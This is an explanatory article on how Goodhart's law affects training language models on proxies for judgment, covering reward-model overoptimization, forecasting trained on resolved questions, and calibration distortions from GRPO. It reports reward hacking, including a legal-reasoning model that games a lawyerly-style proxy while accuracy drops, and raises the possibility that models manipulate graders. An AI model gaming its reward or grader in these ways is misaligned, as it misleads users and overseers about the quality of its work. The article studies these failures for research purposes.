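# Training AI judgment and mediation on weak proxies: how Goodhart's law applies to forecasting, strategic advice and negotiation support

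## Goodhart's law and the difficulty of grading judgment

Companies and research groups now train language models on tasks that call for judgment, such as estimating the probability that a ceasefire holds, recommending a strategy to a ministry, or drafting a compromise that two hostile groups could both sign. Good work on these tasks means accurate probabilities, advice that leads to good decisions, and agreements that last, but measuring these is slow and sometimes impossible. Training requires a score for every answer, so developers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing they want. For example, a user's approval is a proxy for good advice, and the share of participants who endorse a mediator's text is a proxy for a good settlement.

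Training against a proxy often works for a while, but it carries a risk that economists, and later computer scientists, call Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. For AI advisers, the worry is hollow judgment, meaning advice that scores well with graders but does not improve accuracy or results. How serious the risk is depends mostly on the kind of error in the proxy and on whether anyone can check the answers another way.

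### Training by reward

A language model may answer the same question differently each time because it assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text and draws from them. Training by reward changes those probabilities. The model answers, a grader gives the answer a numerical score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. The grader may be a person, a second model, a rubric (a written list of criteria) or a recorded outcome, such as whether a forecast event took place. The algorithm uses only the score, so if a careful analysis and a confident bluff both earn 8 out of 10, training reinforces them equally.

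Human grading is slow and expensive, so developers usually turn to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, developers fit a reward model to these preferences, and the reward model then grades new answers automatically. OpenAI, in a post on the mathematics of the method, says that it uses reward models because judging how helpful or accurate a response is requires careful human checking. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the model. KL divergence, the usual measure of this distance, expresses in nats (units of information) how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from the reference copy's.

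The reward can differ from the aim because the reward model mispredicts what people prefer, or because people prefer the wrong answer. Researchers have measured the first gap fairly well. The second is much harder to study and is probably larger for tasks that require judgment.

### Four ways a proxy fails

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, in a discussion of British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). This is narrower than the modern slogan. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the slogan's general wording to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern a year later. Because the slogan covers several mechanisms, Manheim and Garrabrant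 sorted them into four categories.

Regressional failure comes from noise in the proxy. If a proxy equals the true goal plus some error, choosing the highest score partly selects for error. A minister who asks for twenty strategies and adopts the one with the highest projected benefit has probably adopted one of the more overrated ones. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) links this to the optimizer's curse in decision theory, where the option that looks best tends to fall short of its estimate.

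Extremal failure occurs when optimization pushes answers outside the range where anyone has observed the proxy to work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns to favour length, and the language model ends up producing very long answers where short ones would do. An adviser trained this way would give its client far more to read than necessary. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that extremal failure is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because behaviour changes sharply as optimization increases.

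Causal failure occurs when a grader rewards a feature that correlates with good judgment but does not cause it. Forecasters who have researched a question tend to be more accurate, and they probably also cite more figures. If a model is rewarded for citing figures, it will cite them whether or not it has done the research. Regressional and extremal failures can arise just from selecting among existing answers, but in causal failure the intervention itself breaks the link between measure and goal.

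Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own aims. If a ministry announces that it will buy whichever forecasting system scores best on a public list of questions, a vendor can tune its system to that list and neglect everything else. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this case to Campbell's law, the observation that heavy use of a social indicator in decisions encourages people to corrupt it. A language model could also be the second party if it could deliberately manipulate its grader. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to do this, and warned that their measurements might not hold for sufficiently strong models.

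### Picking the best of 1,000 answers

Noise is the easiest of these failures to quantify. Suppose the quality of a model's answers to a request is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the proxy is quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. A developer generates 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Developers use this method in practice and call it best-of-n sampling.

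The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If real quality has variance 1 and the noise has variance 4, the proxy scores have variance 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.24, so the winner scores about 7.25 above the mean. Gao and colleagues' rule for this case is that the winner's lead divides between quality and noise in proportion to their variances. Quality accounts for one fifth of the variance, so the winner's real quality is about 1.45 above the mean.

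| Variance of the noise | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect grader) | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| 0.25 | 3.62 | 2.90 |
| 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 4 | 7.25 | 1.45 |

The worst grader in the table gives the highest score. It needs a thousand answers to reach a true quality of 1.45, which a perfect grader would reach by choosing among only eight or nine. Under these assumptions true quality is always a fixed fraction of the proxy score, so more selection always helps a little. Going from a thousand answers to a million raises true quality from 1.45 to about 2.2. The developer does far more selection than a perfect grader would need, and the client gets a score that overstates the answer's quality, but the client still does better than with an answer drawn at random.

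El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the error, roughly on how often the proxy is very wrong rather than slightly wrong. A grader who misjudges every memo by a little is safer to optimize against than one who is nearly always right but greatly overrates a particular kind of bad memo.

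### When polish crowds out substance

Quality can also fall because the proxy and the goal compete for the same resources. A briefing has limited length, and a model has limited capacity to improve at everything at once. The philosopher Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two goods, happiness and beauty. Applied to advice, the goods could be polish (x) and substance (y). The total value is x + y, neither can go below zero, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y at or below 20. The best feasible combination has about 3.32 of each, for a value of 6.64. If the grader scores only polish, training pushes x to its maximum of about 4.25, and y falls to zero. An adviser that began at 3 and 3, with a value of 6, ends with a value of about 4.25.

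An adviser that began at 2 and 2 also ends at 4.25, which is a small improvement. So the example does not show that proxies always do damage, and Neth does not claim that it does. The underlying theorem, from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, is that when resources are limited, maximizing a proxy eventually drives every feature it omits to its lowest possible level. Concluding that the result is worse than doing nothing requires a further premise, that some omitted feature is currently above its minimum and that losing it would leave things worse than they are now, whatever the gains elsewhere. This premise seems plausible for advice, since a recommendation with no substance is worth less than a clumsy but informed one. The theorem concerns the long run, however, and does not specify how quickly the loss arrives.

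*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model chooses among three answers with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and true acceptability 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60 percent acceptability and 40 percent an unrelated, spurious score. If we assume for illustration that the spurious score is 0 for the two common answers and 1 for the rare one, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the rarest and worst answer gets the highest reward.

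RLHF multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a smaller λ means stronger optimization. Before training, the average acceptability is 0.74. With λ at 0.1 it rises to 0.82, because training mostly shifts probability from the second answer to the first. With λ at 0.02 it drops to 0.47, because the model gives the worst answer 86 percent of the time. A developer who checked the reward against quality before training, or after light training, would have found nothing wrong.

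### Measuring over-optimization

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured this rise and fall in real language models. Collecting the enormous number of comparisons needed from human raters would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and defined its score as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized GPT-3 family language models against the proxies, using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

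The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score under best-of-n sampling followed

R = d(α − βd),

and under reinforcement learning

R = d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the reward model. In the best-of-n formula the peak comes at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. The formula was no mere after-the-fact fit, either. The team settled on it using data up to n = 1,000 and then ran best-of-60,000, where it held up.

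Larger reward models gave higher peaks and gentler declines. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models learned almost nothing. A penalty on KL divergence acted much like stopping early and did not improve the trade-off, though Gao and colleagues suspected this result was sensitive to their settings. They argued that noise alone could not explain the decline, for the reason shown in the best-of-1,000 example, and attributed most of it to extremal failure. Their analysis suggests that collecting new human labels during training should delay the decline but would not recover the improvement lost to ordinary noise.

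That work was done in 2022 on models that are small by today's standards, but later studies have found the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as the stand-in for quality and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits newer methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem in that study and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same pattern across RLHF, direct methods and selection among candidate answers at inference time.

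Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the peak depends on the amount of preference data, a question Gao and colleagues had left open. Using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, they found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A five-hundredfold increase, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises that term by only about 40 percent. The pattern persisted when they added enough noise to flip a third of the labels. For the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fits about as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. Their theory also implies that the safe amount of optimization, measured in KL divergence, grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. For a skill like strategic advice, where trustworthy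 comparisons are scarce, the peak should come early.

Both studies use a model as the gold standard. Aouad and colleagues list tests with human preferences as future work, and Gao and colleagues say their setting leaves out the second gap, in which raters choose what only appears to match their intent. If human raters reward polish, a perfect reward model will reproduce their mistake, and the gold curve will show no sign of it.

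*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a case closer to professional advice, an experiment on a legal-reasoning model. The proxy reward rose during training while accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 0.43, on a scale from 0 to 1. The trained model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and got 4 right that it had previously missed. Its answers grew by 86 words and used more citations and legal jargon, and a score for how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98. A reader without the answer key could easily have mistaken these changes for improvement. The experiment covered only one model and one reward, so the size of the drop in accuracy may not carry over to other systems.

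### Why judgment is hard to check

Every experiment above had an answer key or a gold score, so the remedy is simply to stop optimizing the proxy when that score peaks. Neth similarly recommends optimizing proxies in general until things start getting worse, then stopping to look for a better proxy. Following this advice requires only a sense of whether true value is rising or falling.

Code and mathematics are usually fairly easy to grade. A developer can run a program against tests in seconds, compare a numerical answer with the known one, or pass a formal proof through software that checks each step. Tests can be incomplete, and a model can learn to pass them without solving the problem, but another test is easy to write, and failing it shows that the solution is wrong. Forecasting is an intermediate case. A proper scoring rule (a score that a forecaster maximizes in expectation by reporting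 its true belief) can turn the outcome into a reward, but only after the event.

Strategic advice and mediation are harder to grade, partly because their results take so long to appear. It may take ten years to learn whether a recommendation on industrial policy was good, and by then the developer will have long since replaced the model that made it. Other events will also have affected the result, so it may be hard to say how much of it the advice caused.

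Judgment is also hard to grade because graders can't observe the outcome of the option not taken. A programmer can run two versions of a program and compare them, but a government that signs a treaty never sees what would have happened if it had refused. Even with a complete record of what did happen, someone has to estimate the alternative, and that estimate is also a judgment that needs grading.

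Grading many decisions would help, but evaluators often have too few. By the usual statistical conventions (5 percent significance, 80 percent power), an evaluator needs about 200 independent, comparable decisions to distinguish an adviser whose recommendations succeed 60 percent of the time from a coin flip. A company setting prices might collect that many in a month, but no foreign ministry faces 200 comparable crises. Training an adviser would require far more decisions than this one evaluation.

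Because of these obstacles, developers fall back on asking people whether the advice seems good, and people tend to favour answers that sound confident. Mediation is also hard to grade because the parties often disagree about what a good settlement would be, and waiting to see the outcome doesn't resolve that. One side may want the fighting over by winter and the other may want its land back, and a text that serves the first aim can fail the second. Neth's model avoids this problem by assuming that some correct trade-off between values exists, and proxies go wrong even then. In a real negotiation, the parties are arguing partly about that trade-off, so grading the mediator requires taking a position on the dispute.

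## How language models are trained to forecast from resolved questions

A yes/no question, such as whether Russia and Ukraine will sign a ceasefire before 1 March 2026, is resolved when it gets its official answer. A developer can then compare the model's probability with the outcome, without anyone having to judge whether the forecast sounded wise. Several research teams have trained language models this way, and accuracy improved on questions the models had not seen. Forecasting is therefore the strongest case so far for training judgment on real outcomes. However, some details of the method are easy to get wrong, including one line of arithmetic in a popular training algorithm that makes models overconfident.

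### From a news story to a reward

Developers start with questions whose answers are already known. Some come from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Language models write others from news stories. For *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) built 8,041 yes/no questions from news events between July 2024 and January 2026, with 7 to 90 days between each forecast and its result.

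The developer then chooses a forecast date before the question resolved and gives the model only information available by that date. For the ceasefire question, the date was 3 December 2025, and the model received summaries of ten articles from the preceding two weeks. Some reported progress in the talks, and others reported that Russia ruled out major concessions. A separate resolver that never saw the forecasts determined the answer from later reporting.

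In training, the model answers each question eight times, each time writing out its reasoning and ending with a probability. The eight probabilities usually differ. A formula computes a reward from each probability and the question's outcome, and the algorithm reinforces the attempts that scored above the group's average. The reward does not depend on the written reasoning, so training does not directly encourage that reasoning to be sound.

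Hiding later information from a model is difficult. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes feature leakage, where the model's input contains information from after the forecast date, from parametric leakage, where the model learned the answer during its original training. Developers can avoid parametric leakage by using only questions that resolve after the model's training data ends.

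Feature leakage is harder to catch. A news archive may carry the wrong date for an article, and the choice of questions can reveal answers. If a question asks whether something will happen by December and it has already resolved in June, the answer is almost certainly yes, because such a question usually can't resolve to "no" before its deadline. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) therefore tested only on questions whose original closing date had passed when they assembled the data. They also had OpenAI's o3 model flag prompts that contained news from after the forecast date. They trained the model on the questions in chronological order and only once each, because repeated passes led it to memorize outcomes.

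*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids leakage by training models on questions about the next day's events. The system draws on 72 websites to generate about 2,000 questions a day and keeps 500, balanced across subjects. At 20:00 the model searches the web and makes its forecasts, and the system stores a complete record of each attempt. At 20:30 the following evening the system looks up the outcomes, fills in the rewards and updates the model. Han and colleagues report that accuracy, probability scores and calibration improved over successive rounds for three open models. The one-day horizon limits what a model can learn about slower events.

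### Why an honest probability scores best

The reward formula has to give the highest expected reward when the model reports its actual probability estimate. The Brier score meets this requirement. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, so training uses the negative of the score as the reward.

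Suppose the event really has probability q. With probability q the forecaster loses (1 − p)², and otherwise it loses p². The expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The term q(1 − q) depends only on the event, so no forecaster can reduce it. The term (p − q)² is the squared difference between the reported and true probabilities, and it is zero only when p = q, which makes the Brier score proper. For an event with a 70 percent chance, an honest forecaster expects to lose 0.21, one who says 90 percent expects to lose 0.25, and one who claims certainty expects to lose 0.30.

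Some plausible loss functions don't reward a model for reporting its true estimate. If the loss were the absolute difference between the forecast p and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), the expected loss for an event with a 70 percent chance would be 0.7 − 0.4p, which is smallest at p = 1. A model trained on this loss would learn to forecast 100 percent whenever it estimated that an event was more likely than not.

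The other common choice is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better. Its expected value is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). The slope is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which equals zero only at p = q, so the log score is proper too. The two scores differ mainly near certainty. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it 1 percent, the log score is −4.6, and at 0.1 percent it is −6.9. The Brier loss rises only from 0.980 to 0.998.

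This works even though nobody knows q. Each question resolves only to yes or no, but if seven in ten questions of some kind resolve yes, the average reward is highest for a forecast of 0.7. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, tested this on artificial data. They sorted 10,000 questions into 20 categories, gave each category a hidden rate of yes answers, and trained a minimal model on only the individual outcomes. With a suitable algorithm, the model's probabilities almost exactly matched the hidden rates.

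Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Researchers usually measure it by sorting forecasts into bins, comparing the average forecast in each bin with the share of events that happened, and averaging the gaps. This average is called the expected calibration error, and it is zero when calibration is perfect. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. In the 2026 test set of Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 28.5 percent of questions resolved yes, so a forecaster who answered 28.5 percent every time would have had perfect calibration and a Brier score of about 0.204. To improve on that score, a forecaster has to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not.

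### When the optimizer undoes the score

A proper score can still mislead training if the algorithm rescales the rewards before using them.

A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares a group of attempts at the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The division keeps updates at a similar size from question to question. In forecasting, it also changes which probability earns the highest expected reward, though it cannot change which answer to a mathematics problem is right.

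If an event has a true probability of 0.8, a model might make two forecasts, 0.75 and 0.85. The higher forecast's Brier score is better by 0.04 when the event happens, which is 80% of the time, and worse by 0.16 when it doesn't. These differences cancel on average, as they should, because both forecasts are equally far from the true probability. But if training divides the differences by the spread of scores in the group, every difference in a group of two becomes the same size. The higher forecast is then rewarded four times for each time it is penalized by the same amount, so training pushes the probability up.

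Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, a paper from Georgia Tech and Amazon, derive the general result for any number of possible outcomes. For a yes/no question, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the probability that training now favours is

q̃ = (q/σ₁) / [q/σ₁ + (1 − q)/σ₀],

where σ₁ is the spread of the rewards across the model's reports if the event happens, and σ₀ is the spread if it does not. The target equals the truth only when the two spreads are equal. If the reports cluster tightly around 0.8, a small change in the forecast moves the Brier reward four times as much when the event fails to happen, so σ₀ is four times σ₁. The formula then gives 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.05), or about 0.94.

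The target also moves as the reports change. Once the reports gather around 0.94, σ₀ is sixteen times σ₁ and the target rises to about 0.985. In this calculation, the odds in favour of the event go from 4 to 1, to 16 to 1, to 64 to 1. The log score gives the same numbers. Ye and colleagues' derivation assumes fixed evidence and a large group, and it describes the pull at only one moment in training, so real runs need not follow this path exactly. With more than two outcomes, the tilt can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between options.

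Bereket and Leskovec's experiments supported the theory. In their artificial test, standard GRPO pushed the forecast for every category to the nearest extreme the model could express, 1 percent or 99 percent. The calibration error was 0.239, against 0.002 for the same algorithm without the division. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict the results of gene-editing experiments, and the calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. In both tests, accuracy, meaning how often the forecast fell on the right side of 50 percent, was nearly identical with and without the division, so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

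Ye and colleagues ran the comparison on real events by training GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, with and without the division. They tested each version on 797 forecasting tasks, with four attempts per task. Many of the questions have more than two options, so they sum the squared errors over all of them. This version of the Brier score runs from 0 to 2, and giving every option equal probability scores 0.771.

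With the Brier score as the reward, the model scored 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it (lower is better). About half of that gap comes from unusable answers, which count as the worst possible forecast. The run with the division produced 121 of them, and the run without it produced 3. The log-reward runs are easier to compare because they had similar numbers of unusable answers, 10 and 13, and the gap was just as large, with scores of 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it. The untrained model scored 0.731, so training on a proper score with the division made the model worse. The share of questions on which the model's top choice was right did not differ significantly in either comparison.

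Turtel and colleagues' 2025 experiments showed the same symptom in another form. With the division, 39.3 percent of forecasts fell below 10 percent or above 90 percent, many of them at exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9 percent without it. Extreme forecasts are sometimes right, but in one case the model wrote that the chance was "almost zero" and then reported a probability of zero.

The remedy is to subtract the average and skip the division, as the main forecasting systems described below do, but this reduces stability. Turtel and colleagues' model, trained without the division, sometimes switched between English and Chinese or produced gibberish. They added penalties for foreign-language passages, nonsense and missing explanations, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

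Ye and colleagues also prove that a second safeguard can break properness. The log score is minus infinity when a forecaster gives zero probability to something that happens, so developers often score any outcome given a probability below 0.001 as if it had been given 0.001. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 0.0005. A report of zero then scores the same as an honest report if the disaster happens, and slightly better if it does not. This hardly matters for ordinary questions, but it does for rare catastrophes, where the difference between one in two thousand and zero may be the reason for asking. The Brier score avoids this problem because it needs no floor.

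### How much outcome training improves forecasts

Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 Polymarket questions and then, in a larger run, on about 100,000 more that their software had generated. They tested it on 1,265 questions, all with forecast dates after the last training question had resolved. The untrained model had a Brier score of 0.215. The average of seven forecasts from the best trained version scored 0.190, against 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, and its calibration error was 0.062 against o1's 0.093. The improvement over the untrained model is clear, but the lead over o1 in Brier score is small, and a second trained version, which scored 0.192, did not beat o1 by a statistically significant margin.

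In *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines, the forecasting company Mantic reports a gain on a stronger model. Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on roughly 10,000 questions about whether an event would happen by a given date. Research agents gathered the background for each question in advance. The model then described several scenarios for when the event might next occur and weighted them, and the system used these to calculate the probability that the event would happen before the deadline. The reward was the Brier score, without the division. Training was less stable when Mantic tried the log score, possibly because its penalties are much larger.

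The test questions came from a tournament for AI forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Its baseline score is a rescaled log score that gives 100 for perfect foresight and 0 for answering 50 percent every time. Always answering 18.8 percent, the rate of yes answers in the previous tournament, earns 22.3. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models Mantic tested. The typical probability the model gave to the true outcome (a geometric mean) rose from about 65 to 69 percent, compared with about 58 percent for the fixed answer. This useful gain widened the model's lead in score over the fixed answer by more than 40 percent.

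A version without Mantic's research and scenario tools gained only 3 points from training and never reached 38.6, the score of the untrained model that had them. So the research and tools contributed more than the training did. The gain from training may also be overstated. Mantic tested on unseen questions, but the training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025 and the test tournament took place in the second quarter of 2025, so some of the training material could have described events that bore on the test questions. The 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues is less exposed to this problem because it strictly separated training and test questions by date.

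The trained model also made different mistakes from the other models, which can improve a group's combined forecast even when a model is no better on its own. The best blend of five forecasts that Mantic found took two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

The choice among proper scores also matters. Turtel and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 questions with each of five proper scores and tested it on 965 others. They used the Brier score, the log score, the spherical score and two scores from the beta family. The spherical score divides the probability given to the true outcome by a measure of the forecast's overall concentration. Beta(2,8) puts more weight on errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on errors near 50 percent.

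They then used a statistical model to estimate how much of each version's improvement came from changes in bias, information and noise. Bias is the tendency of forecasts to be too high or too low on average, information is signal related to the outcome, and noise is random variation. The last three columns give each source's contribution as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score.

| Reward used in training | Brier score | Calibration error | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
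|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.110 | – | – | – |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

Every trained version beat the untrained model. Correcting bias accounted for the largest share of the improvement in almost every case, and the trained models gave many more low probabilities. Much of what they learned was that most questions of this kind resolve no. That is true of this set of questions but may not hold for questions chosen another way.

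The log and Brier rewards produced about the same accuracy, but the Brier-trained models' forecasts contained more information and the log-trained models' forecasts less noise. These differences in information and noise persisted when Turtel and colleagues repeated both runs with three random seeds each, while the small differences in accuracy varied from run to run. Averaging several forecasts reduces noise, so a user who can ask the model many times might prefer the Brier version, and one who acts on a single answer might prefer the log version. The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the scoring rule, because the training runs also used very different amounts of computation. The Beta(8,8) model wrote about 2,700 tokens per answer and the spherical model about 360.

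In all of these experiments except Han and colleagues', the model was given evidence gathered in advance. Ye and colleagues' system, AlphaBet, trains the model to gather its own. The model can search a dated news archive, read articles and run calculations. It forecasts each event at several dates before resolution, so one outcome can be used to score several forecasts made with different amounts of information. The training set had 1,028 Polymarket events and 3,965 combinations of event and date. On 230 later events, from March to May 2026, training lowered the multi-option Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 and raised the share of correct top choices from 41.6 to 50.5 percent. Training on just one date per event lowered the Brier score only to 0.668.

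To find where the gain came from, Ye and colleagues gave the untrained and trained models the same articles. The trained model scored about 0.06 better. Swapping in the articles the trained model had found improved the scores of every model they tested, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, by 0.011 to 0.016. So most of the gain came from turning evidence into probabilities more accurately, though the trained model also searched somewhat better.

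In the same study, Ye and colleagues reproduced a rival method, OpenForecaster, which trains a model on a fixed set of articles, and then gave the trained model search tools. It made fewer tool calls than the untrained model, 8.3 per forecast against 12.4, and its Brier score on the Polymarket events was worse, at 0.765. The worse score may be partly due to its output format, which gives one answer with a confidence level and leaves the remaining probability to be spread evenly. The trained model did improve on a second benchmark, but training a model to forecast from the articles it is given may not teach it to search for more.

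### Against expert forecasters and markets

AI systems now compete with good human forecasters. In autumn 2025, Mantic's system beat the community prediction (the combined forecast of the participants) and most of the professional forecasters in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament for amateurs and professionals. The system used general models with no forecasting-specific training, so the result reflects their general ability and Mantic's research process. Mantic, which sells forecasting, says the top systems are approaching the accuracy of superforecasters, the small group of people who forecast unusually well year after year. Its tournament results are public, which makes them fairly hard to exaggerate.

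Prediction markets still forecast better than language models. On the 1,265 questions in Turtel and colleagues' 2025 test, Polymarket prices had a Brier score of 0.151, against 0.190 for the best trained model. Ye and colleagues more recently compared forecasts of events from March to May 2026 with the market's probabilities on the same dates. On a typical question, AlphaBet assigned the true outcome about two-thirds of the probability that the market did. The figure was about 70 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best general model they ran with the same tools, and less than half for the untrained GLM-4.5-Air.

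The comparison with market prices disadvantages the models, which could read only an archive of English-language news, while traders could use anything they knew. Even so, the market price was the better source for a government that wants the most accurate forecast on a question with an active market. For the many questions that no market covers, the relevant comparison is with human experts, and the models look much stronger against experts than against markets.

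A model that is less accurate than a market overall can also still add information to it. Turtel and colleagues simulated one-share bets on all 1,265 questions, buying or selling wherever the model disagreed with the price and adding a cent for costs. The best model made $52 on $433 of purchases. Nearly all the profit came from questions the market priced between 40 and 60 percent, where the model's bets won about 12 percentage points more often than the prices implied. Where the market was confident, the model did no better than chance. I would not read much into the dollar figure, because even the untrained model made a profit, which suggests that some of the quoted prices were out of date.

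All of this concerns forecasting events, which requires reading and weighing reports. For numerical series such as energy demand, Xu and colleagues find no established evidence that language models extrapolate better than specialized statistical models. In one study they cite, removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it.

It is still unclear how much outcome training would improve the best models. It brought gpt-oss-120b level with the leading general models in Mantic's test, and GLM-4.5-Air close to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Ye and colleagues' test, but both models started well behind. Mantic names training a larger model as a next step, which would show whether the best general models have already learned most of what outcome training can teach.

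## What is lost when training questions resolve within weeks

The forecasting results described so far come almost entirely from questions that resolved within weeks or months. The gap between forecast and answer was at most 90 days for Turtel and colleagues' 2026 questions and one day for Han and colleagues' system. Governments often need forecasts five or ten years ahead and some idea of how their own choices would change the outcome. Short-range accuracy is therefore a proxy for the judgment they want. Developers use it because they can compute it, and that choice determines which questions a model trains on and which mistakes affect its score.

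### Which questions resolve in time

A training question has to resolve after the model's original training data ends and before its further training starts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that this window is shrinking, because companies release models sooner after the data ends and replace them faster. If a model's data ends in January and the developer trains it further in July, no question can have a horizon longer than six months.

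Training in date order, as Turtel and colleagues did, shortens the forecasting horizon further. By the time a model trains on the June questions, it has already learned how May turned out, so it is only trained to forecast a short way ahead, as Paleka and colleagues point out.

Short windows also produce mostly "no" answers. If an event has a 2 percent chance of happening each month, 94 percent of three-month questions about it resolve no. Much of the improvement in the last section's trained models came from a habit of giving low probabilities. That habit suits three-month questions, but over ten years the same event has a 91 percent chance of happening.

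The questions are also concentrated in a few subjects. ForecastBench, a widely used test, held 6,402 questions when Paleka and colleagues examined it. Half came from one database of armed conflicts, and all of those followed one of two templates. One template, for example, asked whether a country would see more of a given type of event over 30 days than its recent average. Of the 914 questions from Polymarket, 468 were about sport. In another test, ProphetArena, 81 percent of the questions are about sport, according to *OpenForecaster*, a post about a forecasting model discussed below.

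Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, collected about 10,000 questions from three prediction sites and had 392 left after removing thinly traded, personal and trivial ones. They tested four models on 150 of these, 25 in each of six subjects, without giving them any news. All four got between 84 and 88 percent right on geopolitics and between 40 and 60 percent right on finance and sport. With so few questions per subject, any single figure could be off by 15 or 20 points, but the gap appeared in every model. An average score therefore depends heavily on the mix of subjects. The models' probability scores are harder to use, because GPT-4.1's Brier score on geopolitics was 0.40, and a model with 88 percent accuracy can't score worse than 0.34 if its probabilities agree with its yes/no answers.

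These training sets contain almost no questions about what a policy would cause, because later events rarely settle them. A developer can ask whether fighting in a country will fall by June and then check. But a developer can't check whether it would fall if peacekeepers arrived unless they do arrive, and even then the result may mislead. If governments tend to send peacekeepers to the worst conflicts, a model trained on outcomes will learn that violence stays high where peacekeepers go. That pattern would make its forecasts accurate, but it would be a bad basis for deciding whether to send peacekeepers, because it doesn't show what effect they have.

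### An error that short questions barely register

Suppose a country has a 2 percent chance of a coup each month. Over three months the chance is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9 percent. A forecaster who says 3 percent has understated the risk by about half, yet the expected Brier loss rises by only (0.059 − 0.03)², about 0.0008. Random variation in scores on individual questions is far larger. An evaluator would need roughly 1,000 independent questions for the gap between this forecaster and a perfect one to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold for ruling out chance, and about 2,000 to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

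If the forecaster applies the same belief to ten years, or 40 quarters, the forecast becomes 1 − 0.97⁴⁰, which is 70 percent. The true figure is 91 percent, and the extra loss is about fifty times as large as before.

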